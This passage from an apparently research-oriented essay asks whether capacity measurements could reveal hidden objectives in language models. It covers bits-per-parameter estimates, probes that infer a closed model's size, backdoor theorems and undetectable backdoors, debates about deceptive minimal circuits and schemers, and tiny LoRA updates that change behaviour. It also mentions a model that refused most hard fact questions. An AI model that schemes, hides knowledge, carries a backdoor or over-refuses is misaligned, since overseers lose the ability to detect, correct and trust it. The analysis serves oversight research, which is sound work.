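Regularisation is probably one reason the figure in the last row is low. Song and Ye used heavy weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make memorising harder. Song and Ye chose these settings to study when networks stop memorising and learn a rule, and they describe their totals as storage the networks achieved, not as an upper bound on capacity.

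The search for good training settings matters as well. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically. The time available also matters, because memorising gets much slower as a network fills up. Song and Ye found that the number of passes through the data grew roughly as

12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the size of the dataset as a fraction of estimated capacity. Filling a tenth of a network takes about 37 passes by this formula, and filling half takes about 3,100.

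None of these studies varies all the conditions at once, so it is unclear how much of the gap each condition explains. The figures are all lower limits, so they do not contradict each other. If capacity means the most a design can hold, 3.6 is the best of these estimates for GPT-style models, and the true value may be higher. A lower figure could still be the better guide to how much a particular training run would store.

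### Estimating a closed model's size from outside

These experiments require training a network from scratch. An outsider may not even know how many parameters a commercial model has. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tries to infer this number from how many obscure facts the model knows. A model cannot work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so it has to store the year. If it could be any of 500 years, that takes about 9 bits.

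The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, covering things like the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li gave it to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(number of parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

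The first version, from April, put the same model at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two main reasons to distrust that number. First, the scoring subtracted marks for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative total for a difficulty level to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more, which made the line too flat and the largest models look too big. Second, about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems brought GPT-5.5 down to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC offer this number only as evidence of how unstable the method is, though they think the basic idea is sound. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised version removes the penalty and most of the ambiguous questions.

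The slope of the line makes the estimate very sensitive to refusals, since a 10-point drop in accuracy reduces the estimated size more than fourfold. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and refused 85 per cent of the questions at one of the hard levels, where the older model refused 15 per cent. Taken literally, its score would make it about 22 times smaller. Li attributes most of the difference to the refusals and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits. A model that deliberately concealed what it knew would also look smaller than it is, so an overseer cannot use a low estimate to rule out a large capacity.

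### Representing a feature and computing one

Bits per parameter measure how many unrelated facts a network can memorise. Capacity also includes computation, which has different limits.

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as whether a text is in French. Networks seem to represent many features as directions in the space of their activations. With n neurons there are only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at once, because then they interfere very little with each other.

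Representing m′ features can take as few as O(log m′) neurons, where O means "up to a constant factor". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing new features takes far more neurons. One of its tasks is to compute m′ ANDs, each on when both features in a chosen pair are on.

Their argument counts tasks. Suppose one architecture must be able to carry out any task in some family, depending on its parameters. Two different tasks need two different parameter settings, so the parameters must contain at least log2(number of tasks) bits. For example, 1,000 features can be rearranged in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 ways, and specifying one of these takes about 8,500 bits. In general, m′ output features need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits,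 then n² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, which gives

number of features computed ≤ O(n² / log n)

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, n²/log2 n is about 1.4 million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The limit on how many features the same neurons could represent is exponential in 4,096. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some errors and construct networks that come close to it.

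*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can compute the AND of every pair among m features with fewer neurons than pairs. The simple method uses one neuron per pair, or about m²/2 in total. In the paper's construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons that receive two particular features shows whether both are on. If so, all of those neurons fire, and otherwise only a few do by chance. This takes about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

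Adler and Shavit's bound comes from having to choose among many possible tasks, so it does not rule out getting m²/2 results from so few neurons. Computing every pair is a single task, so the parameters do not have to specify which pairs to use. By the same counting, picking out one particular pair from a million features takes only about 39 bits.

These capacities also depend on how many errors are acceptable. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to read the AND of every pair from a random arrangement of features. Making the average number of errors approach zero can take twice as many dimensions as making every answer right with near certainty, because a few rare arrangements produce many errors at once. A badly chosen firing threshold can quadruple the number of dimensions needed.

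### Why storage is not computation

If a network computes the AND of 1,000 chosen pairs from a set of 1,000 features, specifying the pairs takes about 19 bits each, or 19,000 bits in total. With four features on at a time, there are 41 billion possible inputs, and the same specification covers all of them. A network that memorised a separate answer for every input would need at least 41 billion bits, one for each answer.

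A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data also won't necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some of the smaller transformers had more than enough estimated capacity to memorise all the training examples, but they learned the general rule without memorising first, because learning the rule was faster.

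A network can have plenty of one kind of capacity and little of the other. In Basareh and colleagues' largest network, nearly all the parameters were rows in a table, and a few thousand made up the rest of the network. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Li's data, the total number of parameters was a better predictor of how many facts such models could recall than the number active at a time, since a fact can be stored in a part of the network that rarely runs. The number of layers also limits how many steps a network can compute in one pass. A short rule that must be applied many times in sequence, like the cellular automata in the epiplexity experiments, takes few bits to describe but may need more steps than one pass allows.

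An overseer therefore can't tell from a measurement of spare bits alone whether a model has room for more computation. Storage is the relevant measure for someone worried about a long list of memorised passwords, but a model that secretly plans ahead would also need enough neurons and layers.

### A subtraction for an 8-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 0.785 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 6.3 billion bits. The total slack is the capacity minus the task's demand in bits. Suppose the task is to know everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that these come to at most 20.5 billion words and believe that they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, though this is a rough judgement.

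| Bits per parameter | Capacity (billions of bits) | Capacity minus 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 28.8 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.785 | 6.3 | −7.7 |

If the task really demanded 14 billion bits, the model could hold all of it with more than half its capacity to spare at the highest rate, but could not hold the whole task at the lowest. The two capacity estimates differ by 22.5 billion bits. Even with an agreed method, an error of 0.01 bits per parameter would change the estimate by 80 million bits, while a hidden objective might take only a few hundred. Morris and colleagues' measurements on random data also come from networks with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their rate to this model requires a 400-fold extrapolation.

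If the 3.6 rate and the 14-billion figure are both sound, the first row supports the conclusion that the model has at least 14.8 billion bits of slack for this task. How much of that slack is empty depends on the model's used complexity.

### A task with no limit

Language models are usually trained to predict text of every kind, not only Wikipedia and textbooks, so there is always another fact that would help. A model that has stored the date a village's bridge opened will predict text about the village's history slightly better. A few facts appear constantly on the web and a huge number appear only once or twice, and larger models store more of these rare facts. In Li's test, even the best models answered only 22 to 28 per cent of the hardest questions.

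Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 7 terabytes of data. That is about 2,000 times the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be about 200 times too big. If the standard is to predict all of this text as well as possible, the demand very probably exceeds the model's capacity, and subtracting it from that capacity gives a negative number. Any true fact the model has learned is also part of the task by that standard.

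The model may not be full, because its training may have shown it many facts too rarely for it to store them efficiently, as in the experiment with 100 exposures. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until the data exceeded the networks' capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and began to generalise, perhaps because sharing information between passages saves space. So a model that has run out of room to memorise can keep improving at its task by replacing some of what it holds.

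An overseer could make the demand finite by setting a level of performance, such as the suspect model's own average loss on ordinary text. But the smallest known model that reaches a given level keeps getting smaller, as it did in the addition contest. According to Li, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Anyone who had estimated the demand for that score from the older model's size would have set it at least ten times too high.

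Models have not made similar efficiency gains in storing obscure facts. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models were not clearly more accurate on obscure facts than older models of the same size. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this finding in several ways, using the first version of Li's paper, and it held up. The capacity needed to store a fixed list of facts may therefore be fairly stable, while the capacity needed for reasoning is still falling. A general-purpose model needs capacity for both, and nobody can yet measure how many of its parameters serve each.

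## Theory: whether a hidden objective needs spare capacity

Estimates of a large language model's spare capacity can differ by billions of bits, so they cannot reveal a small hidden objective. They might still be useful if every hidden objective needed some minimum amount of spare capacity, because an overseer could then rule one out in any model that had less. Manoj and Blum proved a theorem of this kind for backdoors in simple classifiers. For objectives that a model develops during ordinary training, there are only informal arguments, and they reach different conclusions.

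### Memorisation capacity

In Manoj and Blum's setting, a learner picks a classifier from a fixed set H that makes as few errors as possible on the training data. One classifier in H, h*, is always right. As in the spam example, an attacker chooses a patch, which is a change to an input that leaves its correct label the same, and adds patched, wrongly labelled examples to the training data. The attack succeeds if some classifier in H fits all the clean and patched data without error, and the learner's classifier gives the attacker's label to nearly all patched inputs.

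Memorisation capacity is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier could memorise while behaving exactly like h* on ordinary data. More precisely, it is the largest k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets X_1, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b_1, …, b_k (each +1 or −1), H contains a classifier ĥ with

ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1

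The probability is over ordinary inputs. The sets are irrelevant because an ordinary input has zero probability of falling in any of them. If that probability were positive for X_i, any classifier that gave X_i the wrong label would disagree with h* on some ordinary data.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can reach by patching inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the memorisation capacity for these sets is at least 1, and that no attack can succeed if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once. Memorisation capacity is never more than the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

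### Three worked examples

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers based on whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose such a spam filter uses d = 100 features, but ordinary emails vary in only s = 10 independent directions. In the simplest case, the other 90 features are always zero, so their weights don't affect the filter's answers on ordinary mail. If one of these weights is large enough to outweigh everything else, a trigger that switches on its feature decides the answer. Manoj and Blum show that the memorisation capacity is at least d − s, which is 90 here. The pixels that are blank in every digit image are unused directions of the same kind.

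The memorisation capacity can also be zero. One example is a set of classifiers that divide a disc of evenly scattered points with a straight line through its centre. Turning the correct line by one degree relabels two thin wedges containing about 0.6 per cent of the points. Any other line through the centre also misclassifies some ordinary inputs, so none of these classifiers can memorise anything extra. The same is true in more dimensions, as long as the data can fall anywhere in a solid region with no dents or holes.

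A flexible enough set of classifiers can make room for a backdoor even without a region that ordinary data never reach. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each classifier can switch between +1 and −1 at most d times. The correct classifier switches s times. Changing the label of a single point takes two extra switches, one on each side, and a single point has zero probability of coming up. The memorisation capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With s = 2 and d = 12, the learner can memorise at least 5 stray points. Here d is a capacity and s a task demand, so the slack between them is enough to give a lower bound on how much a classifier could hide. I know of no comparable formula for a language model.

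### What the theorem leaves open

Memorisation capacity depends on the design, the task, the data and the patches available to an attacker, but not on any particular trained model. A clean linear filter and a backdoored one of the same design both have a capacity of at least 90. The theorem therefore concerns whether a design has room for a backdoor and cannot show whether a model contains one. The threshold is low, since room for one irrelevant set is enough. Neural networks can memorise tens of thousands of random labels, so nearly all probably meet it.

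The proofs cover tasks with two labels, each applying to at least about one input in 50, and a learner that only minimises training error. Stricter training requirements may expose the attack. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, the learner must separate the two classes by a wide margin. Once the data contain enough patched examples, no classifier can do this, and the failure is a sign that something is wrong. The definition of memorisation capacity could in principle apply to deep networks, but the worked examples are all far simpler, so the theorem does not directly cover the models that concern AI safety researchers.

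Another limit is the requirement that a backdoored classifier agree exactly with h* on ordinary data, since a real attacker can accept a few extra mistakes. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. If ordinary data never vary in some direction, a linear model can hold a backdoor without any change in its ordinary behaviour, as in the example with 90 unused features. If the data vary in every direction, the backdoor has a side effect, but the paper's bound on the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound extends to networks of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative. A memorisation capacity of zero therefore rules out a backdoor without side effects, but not one whose side effects are too small to notice.

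Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a very small case exactly. Their model has a single neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The terms with w and c form a linear classifier, and β sets the strength of an extra, curved response along the direction u. Training on clean data leaves β at zero, so it is a spare parameter, but poisoned data makes it nonzero and the curved term then detects the trigger.

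Without the curved term, the model is linear and has no unused direction, because the data vary in every direction. It can still hold a backdoor, so the spare parameter isn't necessary, but when poisoned examples are rare the trigger must be much more conspicuous. In both versions, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned fraction, so a test on ordinary inputs would probably not reveal the backdoor. An auditor of this one neuron could check whether β is nonzero, but in a larger network the same parameter might be nonzero because the legitimate task needs a curved boundary.

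### Can the smallest circuit have aims of its own?

A model might also acquire a hidden objective without an attacker, as a by-product of training for performance. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Open question* (2018) whether this could happen even in the smallest possible solution to a task. He posed the problem for Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of simple logic gates such as AND and NOT.

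The smallest circuit for a task has no gates beyond what the task demands, so its excess use is zero by definition. If such a circuit could never have a hidden objective, every model with a hidden objective would have some excess use. An overseer would then know there was an excess to measure, though measuring it might be hard.

Christiano worries about a program, which he calls a "daemon", that predicts well only because good predictions currently serve some other goal. If circumstances change, the daemon may start giving predictions that serve its goal at the user's expense. Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit for a task cannot be a daemon, because one could make a daemon smaller by removing its reasoning about whether to cooperate. Suppose 1,000 gates work out a prediction, and another 50 work out whether an accurate prediction still serves the goal. As long as the answer is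 always yes, a fixed "yes" can replace the 50 gates. The resulting circuit does the task equally well with 1,000 gates and can no longer decide to predict badly, so the 1,050-gate version was not the smallest.

This is an intuition and not a proof. "Daemon" has no precise definition, and a circuit's gates need not divide neatly into two groups. The same gates might help both to make the prediction and to decide whether to cooperate. In the extreme case, the circuit could be cryptographically scrambled so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one that still does the task. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

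Hidden functions can be provably hard to detect, even for someone who has all the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa showed this for a restricted class of networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Outsiders cannot feasibly find the hidden inputs in these networks if certain lattice problems used in modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

### A circuit that learns while it runs

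*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that for some tasks the smallest circuit would be deceptive. The argument relies on circuits that do some learning of their own. Suppose a circuit has to solve many problems, each of which gives it some labelled images and a new image to classify. If it stored a solution for each problem, it would grow with the number of problems, while a general learning procedure would stay the same size. Hubinger expects that, with enough problems, the smallest circuit would contain a learning procedure that searches for a model to fit the examples and then runs that model.

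Suppose this search finds a deceptive model for at least one of the problems. Hubinger combines all the problems into one large task. The smallest circuit for the large task still contains the learning procedure, so it will run a deceptive model when it is given that problem.

Christiano's shortcut does not help here, because the circuit produces the deceptive reasoning while running rather than containing it in its gates. Choosing the smallest circuit favours a compact search procedure, but such a procedure need not find the most compact model. If this can happen in a neural network, an auditor who measured the weights would find only a general ability to learn, which many legitimate tasks also require.

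A commenter on Hubinger's essay pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search or any particular property of deception. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and replied that the account of search is meant to make the starting assumption plausible. The case for deceptive minimal circuits therefore depends on whether search is the smallest solution.

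Another commenter doubted this. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program themselves, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that people could find. If minimality removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove an unnecessary search and leave only the result. Hubinger answered that for some sets of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a table of results would be far too large, and it is hard to imagine anything much better than following the slope downhill. The commenter agreed that a table would be worse than a search in such cases, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat a search.

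Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, extends the objection from ideal circuits to real networks. Human programmers like short programs, and a search is often the shortest program for a hard problem. But a network's designers fix the amount of computation in advance. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best results from that fixed amount of computation, and any computation used to compare alternatives can't be used to produce a better direct answer. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce bundles of shortcuts more often than searches.

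There are exceptions, such as a random maze, where there may be no shortcuts to learn and a search therefore needs few or no extra resources. Vendrov also uses "search" narrowly, to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. A thermostat acts to reach a target without searching in this sense, and a network might pursue a hidden objective in a similar way. In the comments on the essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used the word for any general method of solving problems, which need not involve listing many options.

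Vendrov's objection is fairly convincing for a network that answers in one pass. It is weaker for current models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, since they have many more steps in which to compare alternatives. The objection also concerns what training usually produces, while Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception altogether. Nobody has settled that question, so an overseer cannot assume that a model that uses no excess capacity is safe. A proof that minimal circuits are safe would not help much in practice, because trained networks are rarely close to minimal, as the gap between hand-made and trained adders shows.

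### How many bits a goal might take

A short program differs from a small circuit because it can run for a very long time, which lets it work out its behaviour from a simple goal instead of storing that behaviour. Hubinger argues that the shortest program for a complex enough task would probably be a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and that most simple goals are not the intended one. Researchers therefore often describe deception as having a short description length but needing a lot of computation.

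*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such a plan, so training could produce schemers with a huge range of goals, including very simple ones. An honestly helpful model needs a more specific goal. If training tends to produce simpler models, this might make schemers more likely. The report tries to estimate the strength of this effect, which depends on how many parameters a simpler goal saves.

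Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them, or 10 billion, to represent at least 10,000 concepts that are at least this complex. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

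Even that estimate is too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty to appear honest. Both kinds of model already contain the concept, so the relevant quantity is the capacity needed to make it the model's goal. Carlsmith discusses a simple picture in which the goal is a pointer to the concept, like a catalogue number. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a thousand trillion, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model.

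If simpler concepts come earlier in the catalogue, they have shorter numbers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, pleasure is at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi is at position 125,355. Writing these positions takes 4 and 17 bits, so a model that pursues pleasure instead of wabi-sabi saves 13 bits. Carlsmith doubts we should rely much on this picture, since nobody knows how a network stores its goals or whether it has anything like a catalogue.

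If this account is even roughly right, a hidden goal needs almost no spare capacity, and the 50 bits it takes up are far smaller than the error in any current estimate of a large model's capacity.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer needs more than the pointer. It also has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and judge when it can safely stop cooperating. It may also sabotage its work in the meantime, and would then have to avoid detection. Carlsmith expects judging when to stop cooperating to be harder than deciding to cooperate, especially if overseers offer false opportunities as traps.

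For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to perform well takes at least ten of those steps, that decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation.

| What the model needs | Rough cost | Share of the model's resources |
|---|---|---|
| A concept such as honesty, from scratch | At most 1 million parameters | 0.0001% of a trillion parameters |
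| A pointer to a concept it already has | At most 50 parameters | 0.000000005% of a trillion parameters |
| Reasoning that leads it to cooperate | At least 10 steps in sequence | 0.1% of 10,000 steps |

By these figures, the share of computation used by the extra reasoning is 1,000 times the share of parameters that a simpler goal could save. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, which would make schemers less likely. But computation and parameters are different resources, so equal percentages of the two may not matter equally. A model could also store the reasoning's conclusion, "do well in training", in its weights instead of repeating the reasoning, which would use more parameters but less computation.

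Carlsmith adds that both effects could be too small to matter. How early the developers stop training, or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning, could easily make more difference than 0.1 per cent of computation. Spare capacity makes training less likely to remove a hidden goal. Parameters that hold the goal harm performance only if the task could have made better use of them, which may not be the case in a model with spare capacity. So a hidden goal may need very little spare capacity to exist, but be more likely to survive training in a model that has plenty.

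### Whether networks have a place for a goal

Much of this depends on the idea that one can replace a model's goal without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this idea in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that a model that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training rewards specialisation, so they expect a network to consist of habits that suit particular situations. On their view, a goal is a description people give of the resulting behaviour, and no separate part of the network stores it.

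If Belrose and Pope are right, the 50-bit estimate does not apply, because there is nowhere to put the pointer. A hidden goal would involve many of the model's habits and would probably take many more bits, which should make it easier to measure. They also think a hidden goal is very unlikely to arise by itself, and put the probability that future AI systems spontaneously begin to scheme at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

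They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They compare this with a similar argument about addition. There are 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers, counting small numbers with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible answers. A network that has learned 992 of the sums could in principle answer the rest in any way, and nearly all of those ways are wrong. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to add. The number of functions that fit the training data is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find.

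Belrose and Pope also criticise the argument that schemers are likely because they are simple. If "simple" means "has a short description" in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. If it refers to what neural networks actually tend to learn, they think the evidence counts against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Backdoored models also do this, but an attacker has to supply training examples to produce the behaviour.

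### A reply in bits

Hubinger replied in a comment on the essay that the comparison with addition should count programs rather than ways of behaving on new inputs. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, the chance that the program begins with a particular sequence of *a* bits is 2^(−*a*), whatever comes afterwards. A program that memorises answers needs a longer specific opening than one that has learned a general rule, so it is rarer. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

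Hubinger then assumes that an honest model and a deceptive one have the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, and differ only in their goals. Let a be the number of bits needed for the simplest honest goal. Let l be the number needed to make a goal long-term, and b the number needed to complete one particular long-term goal. Since any long-term goal will do for a schemer, only the first l bits have to come out right. Deceptive programs are then more common than honest ones by a factor of

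2^(−l) / 2^(−a) = 2^(a − l)

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 40, l = 30 and b = 20. The honest goal takes 40 bits and a complete deceptive goal takes 50, so the simplest honest model is simpler than the simplest deceptive one. Even so, deceptive programs are about 1,000 (2^10) times as common.

Belrose answered that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow this rule, because training does not write programs by tossing coins. Hubinger accepted that real networks differ from the formal model but thought that most corrections would leave the conclusion the same. Neither offered a way to measure a or l in a network, and the size of the advantage depends entirely on the difference between a and l. With a = 30 and l = 40, honest programs would be more common by the same factor.

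Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that the success of networks at addition shows that training is biased towards some solutions, but not whether it is biased towards schemers. Carlsmith thought studying these biases directly would be more productive than arguing about how to count possibilities. This seems the most useful suggestion in the exchange, since direct evidence about training could outweigh either way of counting.

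Hubinger's division into parts also shows why a hidden objective may not be detectable as excess use. A schemer's goal replaces an honest one, whereas a backdoor is added to a model that already does its task. With the numbers above, the deceptive model is only 10 bits longer than the honest model. If the honest goal took 60 bits instead of 40, the deceptive model would be 10 bits shorter. Hubinger thinks *a* is probably larger than *l* + *b*. In that case, the shortest model that does the task would be deceptive and have no excess use, while an honest model would appear to contain something extra.

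### Why one direction is not a short description

The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values may depend on only a few underlying dimensions. One commenter offered as evidence that interpretability researchers often find a single direction in a model's activations linked to a broad trait. For example, a model fine-tuned to write bad code may also start to give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and one or a few directions can often control the whole change. The commenter inferred that a very small part of the model might be responsible for its understanding of morality.

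Another commenter objected that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number works inside the model because the rest of the model contains the information about elephants. Likewise, a position on a scale from bad to good does not describe goodness.

The first commenter then agreed that the content must lie in the weights the direction acts on, which encode how goodness is connected with everything else the model has learned. The number of weights involved is unknown, but it can't exceed the model's total. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, which must also hold everything else it has learned.

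These quantities differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose each layer of such a model has 4,096 units. Specifying a position along a known direction takes 16 bits. Specifying the direction itself takes 65,536 bits, at 16 bits per unit. The weights that give the direction its meaning could take up to 64 billion bits. Intrinsic dimension has the same gap because it doesn't count the pretrained weights.

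A hidden objective that builds on a concept the model already has, such as loyalty to a particular country, might therefore require only a pointer to that concept or a shift along an existing direction. If the objective requires knowledge the model lacks, such as the contents of a private codebook, the model must also store that knowledge, which could take millions of extra bits.

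## Experiments on how few parameters change a model's behaviour

If a goal can be little more than a pointer to something a model has already learned, a few dozen bits might be enough to change what the model does. Nobody has isolated such a pointer inside a network, but researchers have tested how small a trained update can be and found that some tiny updates still change a model's behaviour.

### Shrinking an adapter

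Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k, where r is the adapter's rank. Training then sets r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If W is square with 4,096 rows, it has 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192. This adapter can only add a fixed direction to the output, in proportion to how far the input points along another fixed direction.

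A large model has hundreds of these matrices, so even rank-1 adapters on all of them come to about 3 million parameters for Llama 3 8B. A variant called LoRA-XS first finds the r directions along which W acts most strongly, described by the matrices U, Σ and V. It freezes these and trains only a small r-by-r matrix, R, that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

At rank 1, this leaves one trainable number per matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method they call TinyLoRA. (Morris also led the study that measured capacity with random tokens.) They build R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u, and train only the amount of each:

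R = v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u

Many of the model's matrices can share the same v's, so in the extreme case a single number adjusts the whole model.

TinyLoRA uses the random-subspace equation θ = θ0 + Pw, except that its directions come partly from the pretrained weights. Those directions contain no information about the new task, so the size of the v's is a fair measure of the update.

### Thirteen numbers

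Morris and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train it further on the 7,500 arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each problem, a program rewarded the answers that were exactly right, and training made the rewarded answers more likely.

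Training 13 parameters raised the model's accuracy on separate GSM8K problems from 76 to 91 per cent. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training a single parameter raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent.

In a second series of runs, the researchers trained on harder problems and used six tests. The table shows the scores on five of them and the average over all six. The first and last rows come from an earlier study by another group.

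| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 38.8 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and 196 gave 87 per cent. The untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in this experiment, compared with 76 per cent in the first, so the gain on that test is under 4 points instead of 15. The starting scores probably differ because the two studies prompted the model and scored its answers differently. If so, part of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. The harder tests are better evidence of improved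 reasoning, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

The result also depends on the model. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 16 trained parameters gave only 29 per cent of the full improvement. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and training fewer than five barely improved them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less for the update to add. All the tests were in mathematics.

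### Why imitation needs more

The researchers also trained the model to imitate written solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The model reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues propose an explanation based on how much information each training method gives the model. Imitation trains the model to predict every word of a solution, including arbitrary choices of phrasing, and the data doesn't mark which words matter. If a model needs 75 bits to encode an average solution, the 7,500 solutions contain about 560,000 bits, most of them irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer carries at most one bit, so three passes through the problems, with four answers each, give at most 90,000 bits,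 all of them about whether the answer was right. The model's own wording varies between attempts, so its effects on training tend to cancel out.

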